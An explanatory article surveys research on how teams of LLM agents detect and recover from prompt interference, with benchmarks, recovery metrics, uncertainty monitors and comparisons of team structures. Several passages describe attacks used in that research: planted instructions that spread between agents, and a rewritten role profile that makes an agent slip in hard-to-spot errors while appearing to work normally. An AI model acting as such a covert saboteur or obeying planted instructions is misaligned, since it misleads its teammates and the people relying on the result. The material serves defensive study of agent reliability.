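# How teams of LLM agents detect and correct errors caused by prompt interference

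## Prompt interference and how one agent's error enters a team

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation. An LLM agent puts such a model in a loop with tools. The model reads its input, runs a search or some code, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the task ends. Developers often split a task among several agents that send one another messages.

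Prompt interference is anything in an agent's prompt that pushes it toward a wrong output, such as a typo, a missing sentence, two conflicting rules, a false statement or an instruction inserted by an attacker. In a team, the resulting error can spread through the agents' messages, but a teammate may also catch it. Most research on the subject dates from 2025 and 2026, and its vocabulary isn't settled. Researchers use terms such as prompt chaos, perturbations, faults and misinformed agents, often for different kinds of damage.

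### Agents, prompts and teams

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", and context as the tokens (roughly, word fragments) that the model receives when it generates text. Apart from its training, the context is the model's only source of information. It usually starts with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on the agent's role and rules, followed by the user's request, documents, tool results and earlier messages. Interference can occur in any of these, so "prompt" here means the whole context.

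*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system as a set of specialized agents that work together by exchanging messages. When one agent's output becomes the input to a later step, software copies it into the next agent's context, beside that agent's own instructions, so any error in the output becomes part of the next agent's prompt. Often the software copies only a summary. In one arrangement that Anthropic describes, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent then has the conclusion without most of the evidence it would need to check it.

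Code generation gives a simple case. In the usual team, as Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, describe it, a planner turns the request into a plan, a coder writes the program, and a tester generates and runs test cases. If the code fails, the test report goes back to the coder. Suppose such a team has to write a function that computes a shop's average order value, from this specification:

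- The input is a list of orders, each with an amount and a status.
- Leave out cancelled orders.
- Return the mean amount, rounded to two decimals.
- If no orders remain, return 0.

Now suppose the second line is missing from the coder's prompt. The planner and the tester still have the full text, but the plan includes only the steps of the calculation, not the missing line. The coder is the affected agent, the one whose prompt the interference changed.

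### Kinds of interference

Surface noise, which changes the wording of a prompt but not its meaning, can make a team of agents fail. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4o reword programming problems that three multi-agent systems had already solved, and the systems then failed on between 7.9% and 83.3% of them, depending on the setup. A manual check of 500 rewordings found that 99.2% kept the original meaning. The failure rates come from a deliberate search that kept rewording each problem until a version failed ten times out of ten or the search budget ran out. They show that harmful wordings are easy to find, but are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary paraphrase breaks a team.

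A second kind of prompt interference is missing or shuffled text. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) uses "prompt chaos" to mean replacing, deleting or shuffling prompt text. Deletion can be hard to notice because the remaining text can still read well. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave single agents tasks whose constraints were vague or absent. Their completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but their compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. Such errors are a problem for a team because the work still looks finished.

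Contradictory instructions are rules that an agent cannot follow at the same time, and developers write many of them by accident. A prompt can also contain false information. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a software team with a project manager, a quality-assurance engineer, and a developer agent whose system prompt names the wrong platform and technology stack. Irrelevant information, such as a pasted discussion of another project, belongs with false information because both add material to the prompt that the task does not call for.

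The last kind is a planted instruction to do something the agent's users never asked for, or a planted persona, which is a role description that makes the agent behave like a saboteur. A planted instruction can include a command to pass it on, whereas a false fact spreads only if later agents use it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) traces this risk to teams that trust messages between agents by default, so that one agent's message acts as an unverified control signal for the rest.

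### Local and shared interference

Any of these kinds of interference can be local or shared. Local interference affects one agent's prompt, as in the shop example. Shared interference affects every agent's prompt, for instance because the fault is in the task text or in a document that all the agents read.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six team structures on three Qwen models, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Mean accuracy over the six structures fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when they put a factual error into one agent's input, and by 16 to 27 points when they put it into the shared task input. One team, in which agents exchanged messages in a mesh, fell from 38% accuracy to 8% when the error was in the shared input.

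The small local loss does not prove that teammates corrected anything. The affected agent may simply have had little influence on the answer. To separate such possibilities, Yu and colleagues model each agent in two steps:

change in input = A × (interference + changes in the messages received)

change in output = M × change in input

Here A and M are matrices estimated for each agent from pairs of clean and disturbed runs. Another LLM scores how far the texts differ on several types of error. An error fades if A is small, because the bad message barely alters the next agent's input, or if M is small, because the agent's output barely changes in response. Chaining these estimates along the workflow predicted how the teams ranked in measured sensitivity, with a mean correlation of 0.84. A regression directly from the interference to the final output, ignoring the agents in between, reached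 0.47, so the path an error takes helps predict the damage it does.

### What interference costs an agent working alone

Any claim about teams needs a single agent as its baseline. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered four parts of a single agent's input: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. They changed each part in three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant material, or making its content incorrect, which gives twelve combinations. In a coding task, for example, an incorrect procedure might change "test before merge" to "merge before test". Every edit kept the goal the same and left at least one way to reach the right result. If a deletion made the task impossible as written, the agent could get the missing fact by asking a simulated user.

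Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once clean and once in each damaged version. On APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0, a relative loss of 21.8%. On Toolathlon, a set of long tasks across software applications, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4, a relative loss of 26.4%. Every model scored lower on both benchmarks, but the losses varied widely. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%. I would rely more on the averages than on the figures for individual models, since a clean Toolathlon score of 16 means only four of 25 tasks were solved.

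The losses also depended on whether the damage produced a visible symptom. With one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool description lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about five. An agent tends to notice a missing tool when it tries to call it, but a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error.

Xu and colleagues then read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the clean task but failed the damaged one. In 27 of them, the agent never flagged a value or conclusion as possibly wrong, and it did not flag a possible change to its input in any of the 30. The most common first error, which occurred in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

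One task asked how much value an acquisition would add. The correct answer is the difference between the buyer's trading multiple and the acquisition multiple, times the target's earnings: (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The edit deleted the buyer's multiple, 17.1, from the notes carried over from earlier conversation. The agent could still have found it in a slide deck, where it appeared twice, but instead computed 4.5 × 466 and reported 2,097. The audit covers only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents notice a fault and recover.

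### Contradictions in real system prompts

The edits in that experiment were artificial, but in *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) looked for interference that developers had written into the system prompts of three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (1,490 lines), OpenAI's Codex CLI (298 lines) and Google's Gemini CLI (245 lines).

Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and by whether it commands, forbids, advises or informs. Five rules defined interference between blocks, for example that one block requires what another forbids. Checking every pair under every rule would have taken about 15,680 comparisons, but filtering for shared topics and conflicting commands reduced this to between 100 and 200. Mason also used a looser method, which the paper calls scouring, on all three prompts. Mason gave the full text to a series of different LLMs and asked each to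 note anything interesting. Each later model also received the earlier models' findings and was told to look elsewhere.

The rule-based analysis produced 21 hand-labelled patterns, all from Claude Code:

| Pattern | Number |
|---|---|
| Direct contradictions | 4 |
| The same rule restated in slightly different words | 13 |
| Unclear priority between instructions | 2 |
| Undeclared dependencies between sections | 2 |

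The four contradictions all involve the to-do list tool TodoWrite. General instructions require its constant use, while the instructions for committing code and opening pull requests forbid it. By Mason's count, a simple program without an LLM could have found 20 of the 21 patterns. Scouring added 152 findings across the three prompts. Mason acknowledges in an October 2026 revision having recorded no verdict on whether each one was real, so they are leads more than confirmed defects.

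A model given conflicting "always" and "never" instructions in the same prompt follows one of them without warning. Mason argues from this that the agent that resolves a conflict cannot also be the one that detects it, because its tendency to smooth over contradictions hides them. Mason analysed only the text of the prompts, with a single labeller, and did not test this claim by running the agents to see whether they would flag a conflict.

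The scouring data suggest that having a model read a prompt in order to examine it may be enough to find contradictions, even without using a different model. The first model to read Claude Code's prompt was Claude Opus 4.6, from the same family of models that runs Claude Code, and structural contradictions were among its main themes. This helps with contradictions because both conflicting instructions are in the prompt. A reader who has only the coder's damaged prompt can't tell that a line about cancelled orders is missing.

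### The lost line, and what teammates can do about it

Without that line, the coder writes a function that averages every order. Given orders of 10, 20 and 60 euros, the last of them cancelled, it returns 30 instead of 15. The coder sends the code to the tester with a short summary saying that the function returns the mean of all order amounts. The tester's own prompt contains the missing line, but if the tester trusts the summary, it writes tests to match. These check that orders of 10 and 20 give 15 and that an empty list gives 0. Both tests pass, the tester reports no errors, and the team delivers a function that overstates or understates the shop's average whenever someone cancels an order.

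Zhou and colleagues recorded a real run of this sort. A worker sent a verifier a message missing three required pieces of evidence, the verifier accepted it, and the task failed. Among their failures with complete detection records, 76.2% of those caused by partly missing content gave no immediate signal, but every failure in which the message carrying the evidence never arrived did give one. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes a similar pattern in execution logs, where small omissions at one step pass to later steps and add up to a failure of the whole system.

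In cross-checking, one agent examines another's output against its own evidence, reasoning or tests. Here the tester would reread its copy of the specification and include a cancelled order in a test. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) uses a systematic form, in which the tester receives the specification as a list of checkable rules and writes one test for each.

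Compensation means teammates preserve the team's result by redoing, taking over or working around the affected agent's part. The planner might rewrite the function, or another agent might remove cancelled orders from the list before passing it to the function. Removing the orders works even if nobody has found the bug.

Both depend on an agent still having the missing information. If the line about cancelled orders had been missing from the user's request itself, the tester's tests would contain the same mistake as the coder's code, which statisticians call correlated errors.

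To compare countermeasures, it helps to ask how much of the lost performance each one restores. The recovery rate expresses this as a share:

recovery rate = (defended score − damaged score) / (clean score − damaged score)

The clean score is the team's result without interference, the damaged score is its result with interference and no countermeasure, and the defended score is its result with both. A recovery rate of 0 means the countermeasure recovered none of the lost score, and 1 means it recovered all of it. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled selected agents' functions and then restored the original role prompt of one agent chosen by their method. Accuracy was 0.32 for healthy teams, 0.17 for disabled ones and 0.31 after the repair (the last two are midpoints of reported ranges). The recovery rate is (0.31 − 0.17) / (0.32 − 0.17), or about 93%.

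The recovery rate can fall below 0 if a countermeasure makes matters worse, and rise above 1 if it lifts the team past its clean score, as an extra reviewer might by also catching ordinary mistakes. The rate is also unstable when the interference did little harm. If a local fault lowers a team's accuracy by three points, a one-point change in accuracy moves the recovery rate by a third.

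## How an agent notices that a teammate's output is wrong

In the shop example, the tester had the line about cancelled orders but never checked the coder's summary against it. To correct such an error, an agent must suspect that something is wrong, find the message that contains the error, work out what is wrong with it, and choose a repair. An agent can fail at any of these steps, and each needs different evidence.

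### From suspicion to repair

An agent needs something to compare its teammate's output with before it can suspect an error. This can be a requirement in its own prompt, a conflicting report from another agent, a failed test, or a reply that never arrives. In a shared environment such as the cooking game Overcooked, the agent can also compare the output with what the teammate does. Even after noticing a conflict, an agent with the right answer may still copy a teammate's wrong one.

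Locating an error requires a record of what each agent contributed, because errors often become visible long after they begin. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The two definitions can point to different agents. In the shop team, the first points to the coder, since a correct function would have saved the run, while the second points to the tester, which could still have caught the bug until it reported no errors. Repairing the damaged prompt requires identifying the coder.

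An LLM can also search the log of a failed run for the mistake that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposes three methods: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, or repeatedly splitting the log and deciding which half contains the mistake. All three rely on knowing that the run failed, which teammates don't know while they are still working.

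Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, measured how well teams identify a bad source without that knowledge. They divided patient records and disaster reports among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence, and added false facts to the context that all the agents shared, so the test combines local and shared interference. Averaged over seven models and three settings, the teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but named the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time. When given the complete, reliable information, the same models named it in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and setting.

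Wan and colleagues improved on this with a method called ReGround, which first finds two agents whose claims conflict. It then collects evidence for and against the claims from the other agents, and adds the agent with less support to a list of suspects. After several rounds, it scores each suspect against evidence from agents not on the list. Across the same models and settings, the share of correctly named agents rose to about 58%, and the share of correct answers to about 74%.

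A correct answer is poor evidence that any agent noticed the error, because often the question didn't depend on the false facts. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases that a team had answered correctly while false information remained in its shared notes, and asked for a broader clinical plan based on the same notes. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on reliable notes.

An agent diagnoses an error by comparing its teammate's reply with the original request. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found problems with tools or evidence in 1,430 records of agent runs. In 715 of them, agents failed to retrieve the evidence they needed or attached it to the wrong entity, step or question. In 567, they supported an answer with weak or invented evidence. Misattached facts need to be looked up again, and unsupported claims need a source.

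An agent needs to identify the type of fault correctly to choose the right repair. Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection on 106 failed runs. Resending lost requests and discarding duplicates rescued 67.9% of the runs, while checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued only the other 32.1%. Fetching evidence again also requires a route that the fault doesn't affect. In a team with a single chain of messages, the two protections together rescued all 18 runs when the fault hit only the first delivery, but none when it also hit the repeat deliveries.

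### One unreliable colleague

*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnCoBench, the most detailed test of all four steps. A main agent has to decide whether any of three candidates meets a list of conditions and, if one does, calculate a number for that candidate. The facts are in other agents' private records, so the main agent has to ask for them.

Each of the 1,000 task groups has four versions with the same correct answer. In the reliable version, every colleague answers properly. In the other versions, one colleague whose facts are indispensable does one of the following:

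- It answers for the wrong place, period or definition (misaligned).
- It gives a true answer that is too vague to use (incomplete).
- It does not answer the first request (missed).

In one task, a committee wants to appoint a mine director, who must have passed a background check in March 2026. Marcus Vance passed it and is the only eligible candidate, so the correct answer is to appoint him with a package of 45,000 + 15,000 = 60,000 Australian dollars. In the misaligned version, a colleague replies that Vance did not pass the April check, which is true but irrelevant. An agent that mistakes this for the March result rejects him. In the incomplete version, a colleague says Vance has between 5 and 30 years of underground experience. He has 17, but the range doesn't show whether he meets the 12-year requirement.

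Thirteen models served as the main agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which both the decision and the number were correct.

| Main agent | Reliable | Misaligned | Incomplete | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| Qwen4-Max | 98.2 | 85.1 | 99.2 | 97.7 |
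| Hy4 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| Hy4-Flash | 99.2 | 55.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.4 | 35.1 | 87.8 | 96.2 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1 | 45.5 | 90.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4 | 11.6 | 64.6 | 87.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 57.1 | 16.9 | 43.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 7.7 | 47.5 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 9.0 | 24.0 | 31.1 |

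A model's skill at a task is a weak guide to how well it handles misaligned evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 perform almost equally well when their colleagues are reliable, but when given a misaligned answer, GPT-5.6 Sol loses 52.9 points and Claude Opus 5 loses 6.0.

In the logs, many runs appear to fail at the first step. In the misaligned version, 53.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs contained no corrective follow-up, compared with 9.2% of Claude Opus 5's and 86.7% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 4 almost never followed up. Most models did follow up with a colleague who had not replied, though not always efficiently. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 2.8 extra rounds on average and spent about half of them waiting, while Claude Opus 5 needed about one.

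To find out which step was failing, Huang and colleagues gave six of the weaker models a hint after the bad reply. There were four levels of hint, each more specific than the last:

| Hint | What the main agent learned |
|---|---|
| Existence | One of the earlier exchanges needs repair |
| Localization | Which exchange it is |
| Diagnosis | What is wrong with it |
| Action | What to do about it |

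No hint contained the missing fact or the answer. In the misaligned version, four of the six models came close to their reliable scores as the hints became more specific. They could carry out the repair but had not worked out on their own that a repair was needed, or which one. Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B stayed far below their reliable scores even with the action hint, so they also had trouble carrying out the repair or using its result. In the incomplete version, the action hint brought all six models close to their reliable scores. In the missed version, five needed no help, and Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered most of its large loss once it knew which request was still open. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the six, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hint would close its gap.

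Huang and colleagues found that a general warning had almost no effect. They added one sentence to the main agent's system prompt, saying that some of its colleagues might be unreliable, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points across the four models and four versions they tested. Gemma 4 31B, for example, went from 11.6% to 13.8% with misaligned evidence. All four models handled such evidence poorly even without the warning, so a stronger model might make better use of it.

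As the number of misaligned colleagues rose from one to two to three, Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 11.6% to 3.5% to 0.2%, and GLM-5.3-Flash's fell from 35.1% to 29.1% to 24.3%. Incomplete answers had less consistent effects. GLM-5.3-Flash stayed near 88%, while Mistral Small 4 fell from 43.7% to 11.8%.

Huang and colleagues also combined the faults, so that one teammate answered for the wrong context, another left out a value and a third missed the first request. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 19.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 45.2%, the highest of the six models shown. If each fault had lowered the score by the same proportion as it did alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 35% and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 66%. Each fault seems to be harder to handle when the others are present.

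All the faults in UnCoBench are scripted replies. The unreliable colleague has the correct fact and gives it when the main agent asks in the right way, so the benchmark tests recovery from a bad output but not from a damaged prompt. A colleague whose own prompt contained the wrong background check would probably repeat its mistake when asked again, and the main agent would need another source.

### Why a missing answer is easier to catch than a wrong one

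If a teammate doesn't send the background check, the main agent can't decide whether Vance is eligible, and its unanswered request is still in its context. With the reply about April, however, the agent can complete every step and produce an answer in the right format, so nothing forces it to stop. It can notice the error from the word "April", but only if it checks the month against the requirement.

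An incomplete answer falls between errors that are easy to notice and errors that are hard to notice. If a condition requires 12 years and a teammate reports a range of 5 to 30, an agent that tries to apply the condition will find that it can't, because the range includes values both below and above 12. Errors in code differ in a similar way: syntactic errors usually stop a program from running, while semantic errors can let it run and return a wrong result.

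Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they damaged messages passing between agents in 100 tasks, including web navigation, software repair and office work. Of 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble and failed later. The silent share was high for failures from partly missing content, and it was 26.3% for corrupted content, 10.0% for outdated messages, 2.3% for lost requests and zero for missed deadlines.

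These faults occurred in transmission, not in any agent's prompt, but the receiving agent faces much the same problem. The count of silent failures also depends on a strict standard, because some tasks required the final answer to rest on specified evidence. A run could therefore fail even with a correct answer, as it did when the verifier in the earlier example accepted an incomplete message.

Sending information by a second route makes up for lost messages but hardly reduces silent failures. In one of Zhou and colleagues' teams, the worker's evidence reached the final decision-maker both directly and through a verifier. In matched runs, this team failed 32.1% of the time, compared with 94.6% for a team with a single chain. Silent failures occurred in 16.6% of its runs and 17.6% of the single-chain team's. In a smaller experiment, the two-route team completed every damaged run successfully,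 but in 97.2% of them an agent accepted incorrect evidence. Adding an explicit evidence check stopped agents from accepting any incorrect evidence.

### Detecting errors from an agent's uncertainty

Another approach measures how uncertain the model was when it wrote its output, which does not require a second copy of the facts. An LLM generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token. The model is more uncertain when the probability is spread over several tokens than when most of it falls on one.

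Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, used this to stop a confused agent before it ruined a game. In their main test, one agent knows what a culprit looks like and another knows what ten suspects look like. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone, which ends the game. Wherever an agent wrote a suspect's number, Barbi and colleagues computed three statistics from the probabilities *p* of the ten likeliest tokens:

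entropy: H = −Σ p log p

varentropy: V = Σ p (log p + H)²

kurtosis: K = Σ p (−log p − H)⁴ / V²

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for an even choice between two suspects and 0.33 for a 90–10 split. Varentropy measures how much a token's surprise value, −log p, varies around its average, which is the entropy. Kurtosis measures how much of that variation comes from extreme values.

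Barbi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on finished games to estimate the chance of success from the turn number and the highest values of these statistics in that turn. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the system wiped the conversation and restarted the game. It used this same repair every time, without confirming, locating or diagnosing an error.

With one restart allowed, the success rate rose by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama with 14 suspects and two restarts. Extra attempts alone don't explain these gains. With Qwen, restarting at random moments raised success from 59.8% to 62.5%, while restarting on the monitor's signal raised it to 70.1%. Redoing only the uncertain agent's turn did not help, possibly because earlier wrong messages were still in the conversation. Games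 were about 1.6 times as long with one restart and 1.9 times as long with two.

In GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishing ground, the monitor raised the fish stock's survival rate from 35% to 55% of runs for one Qwen model. With only 20 test games, each figure has a margin of error of about 20 points.

Barbi and colleagues also read 50 conversations in which the monitor had raised an alarm. In 48% an agent had stated something false, in 16% an agent kept asking about the same suspect, in 8% it had lost track of its role, and in 4% it had forgotten a key fact. They identified no problem in the remaining 24%. The monitor also missed some failures, since 20% of games failed without an alarm.

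The agents' prompts were intact in these games, and prompt interference may be harder to detect this way because a model can repeat a false statement from its prompt with high confidence. The coder in the shop example also has no reason to hesitate, since it is following its damaged prompt when it averages every order.

Asking an agent how sure it is works even less well. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

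An agent's own uncertainty also leaves out whatever went wrong before its turn. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) therefore separates uncertainty that arises at one step from uncertainty passed on from earlier decisions. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, combine the two by examining both the message and the receiver's response to it. For a receiver with one sender, their estimate is:

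risk that the receiver is wrong = σ(b + (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁)

Here b is the evidence from the receiver alone, r is the estimated risk that the sender was wrong, and σ turns the sum into a probability. A trained model takes the exchange as input and outputs δ₀, the exchange's effect on the receiver's risk if the sender was right, and δ₁, its effect if the sender was wrong. For instance, when a tester agrees with a coder, δ₀ could be negative and δ₁ positive, because agreement is reassuring only if the coder was right.

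Ganguly and colleagues tested this method on teams of four small Qwen3 models. It ranked wrong final answers above right ones more reliably, raising the score by about 0.05 on average on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method needs the receiver's finished output, so it can flag an answer for review but can't stop the receiver from accepting a bad message.

### Training agents on planted errors

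Agents might also learn to check one another from examples, but ordinary runs contain few good ones because the first answer is often correct and the checker approves it at once. *CoEvoke* (2026) describes producing more examples by planting errors that the team can still repair. In some runs, the system takes a correct first answer and changes a number, a label or a table entry. In others, it hides a fact from one agent but not the rest. In a third kind of run, a weak model writes the first draft and a stronger one makes any repairs.

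In 1,197 pairs of runs on the same tasks, changing the answer or hiding a fact raised the share of runs with corrective feedback from 0.33% to 99.75%. In another 1,090 pairs, using a weak model for the first draft raised that share from 5.14% to 70.46%. These figures don't measure how often agents detect errors unaided, because the checking agent could have access to a reference solution during data collection. The resulting dataset contains 4,567 recorded runs on software, mathematics and logic tasks.

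The training changed only the agents that judge or verify work, not those that solve the tasks. One experiment compared judges trained on ordinary runs with judges trained on runs with planted errors, using the same tasks and the same number of decisions. In the ordinary data, only 7 of 891 decisions sent work back for repair, compared with 440 in the data with planted errors. Teams whose judges were trained on planted errors solved 42.12% of the problems in ACPBench-Hard, a planning benchmark, compared with 35.38% for teams whose judges were trained on ordinary runs. The test contained no planted errors or reference solutions. The comparison used one model and one training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

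Training a verifier that saw only the proposed code change raised the team's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 24.8% to 32.4%. Training a verifier that also saw part of the earlier work raised the rate from 23.4% to 32.8%. Neither verifier could run code. A team whose reviewer could read the project's files and run its public tests solved 53.2% of the bugs.

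## Team structure and agents assigned to review

A reviewer can compare only the messages that reach it, so the links between agents affect which errors a team can catch. In the shop team, the tester receives one function from one coder. If a second coder had also written the function, working from the full specification, the two versions would return 30 and 15 for the orders of 10, 20 and 60 euros. An agent that received both versions would have a reason to look for a mistake.

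### Linear, flat and hierarchical teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, borrowed three team structures from management science. In a linear team, messages travel in one direction (A → B → C). In a flat team, agents talk back and forth as equals (A ↔ B ↔ C). In a hierarchical team, one agent ranks above others that may also talk among themselves (A → (B ↔ C)). Huang and colleagues chose two existing systems of each kind and made one agent in each faulty.

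| Structure | System | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | User |
| Flat | SPP | 2–5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic |

The judge in Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) is the clearest example of an agent that sees competing answers to the same sub-task. Two debaters answer the same question, and the judge reads both answers before deciding. Agents in a linear team don't see competing answers. MetaGPT's test engineer, for example, can reject the program it receives but has no other program to compare it with.

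In Camel, one kind of flat team, the User gives instructions and the Assistant writes every solution, so the two talk freely about a single piece of work. AgentVerse is hierarchical, but it also has a Critic that checks proposed solutions. The Critic can ask for experts from other fields, but only after it begins to doubt a solution.

### What one faulty agent costs each structure

Huang and colleagues used two methods to make an agent faulty. AutoTransform rewrites the agent's profile, the part of the prompt that describes its role. An LLM works out the agent's task from the profile, lists errors that teammates would find hard to spot, and writes a new profile with instructions to make such errors while appearing to do the usual job. This is local prompt interference, in the form of a planted persona. AutoInject leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the agent's outgoing messages, by default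 replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences in each one. The agent itself still works normally and can correct an error once a teammate points it out.

The teams worked on four tasks: 164 Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot replies to rank as a human would. Scores on all four run from 0 to 100. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both long superseded, so the scores are historical. The averages below come from the version of the paper that Huang and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference.

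| Model and fault | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average loss in points | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The three structures perform about equally well without a fault, but when there is one, the performance of hierarchical teams drops the least with both models and both methods. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can choose a sound one.

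That explanation fits MAD well, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of structure because each system kept its own prompts and roles. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, so MetaGPT is the only linear team and Camel the only flat one on the other three tasks. A more controlled comparison used two four-agent teams on the arithmetic questions. In one, a leader coordinated three workers, and in the other, every agent exchanged answers with every other. The team with a leader fell from 36% to 30% under AutoTransform and to 28% under AutoInject. The team without one fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. With only 50 questions, this means the team without a leader lost one more question than the other team under AutoTransform and two more under AutoInject.

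Hierarchical teams also lost the least with LLaMA-3.1-70B, another older model, but the order of linear and flat teams differed between AutoTransform and AutoInject. Under AutoTransform, linear teams lost 61.9 points and flat teams lost 37.8. Under AutoInject, flat teams lost more, at 40.2 points compared with 35.1 for linear teams.

Zhou and colleagues found a different ranking when they damaged messages in transit. The flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Only the flat team's evidence reached the decision-maker by two routes, and nearly all of its advantage came from failures in that last handover. When the handover message never arrived, its success rate was more than 66 percentage points above that of either other team. When an earlier message failed, the difference was below 0.7 points.

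Both sets of results make sense if the deciding agent needs a second source. MAD's judge has one in the other debater, and Zhou and colleagues' flat team had one in the direct route. A manager who receives everything through one subordinate lacks a second source, as does the last agent in a chain. A stronger model didn't make up for the missing route. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures in matched runs, while switching the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

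The value of a team with a faulty member also depends on the alternative. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares teams with single agents by a ratio:

error amplification factor = team's error rate / single agent's error rate

The factor is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, so the team adds errors if it is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1. On the Python problems, a healthy GPT-3.5 agent working alone failed 41.6% of the time, and one made faulty by AutoTransform failed 96.1% of the time. Teams with one such faulty agent failed 55.2% of the time. The factor is therefore 55.2 / 41.6 = 1.33 against the healthy agent and 55.2 / 96.1 = 0.57 against the faulty one. The teammates corrected many of the faulty agent's errors, but a developer who was sure an agent was healthy would have done better to use it alone.

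### The errors that do most damage

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, scores fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by arithmetic (9.9), ranking replies (5.4) and translation (4.7). Huang and colleagues observed that agents often overlook errors in subjective tasks, which lack strict standards of correctness, so the small loss in translation doesn't mean that teammates caught more errors there. A poor choice of word may lower a translation's score only a little, whereas one wrong line can make a program fail all its tests.

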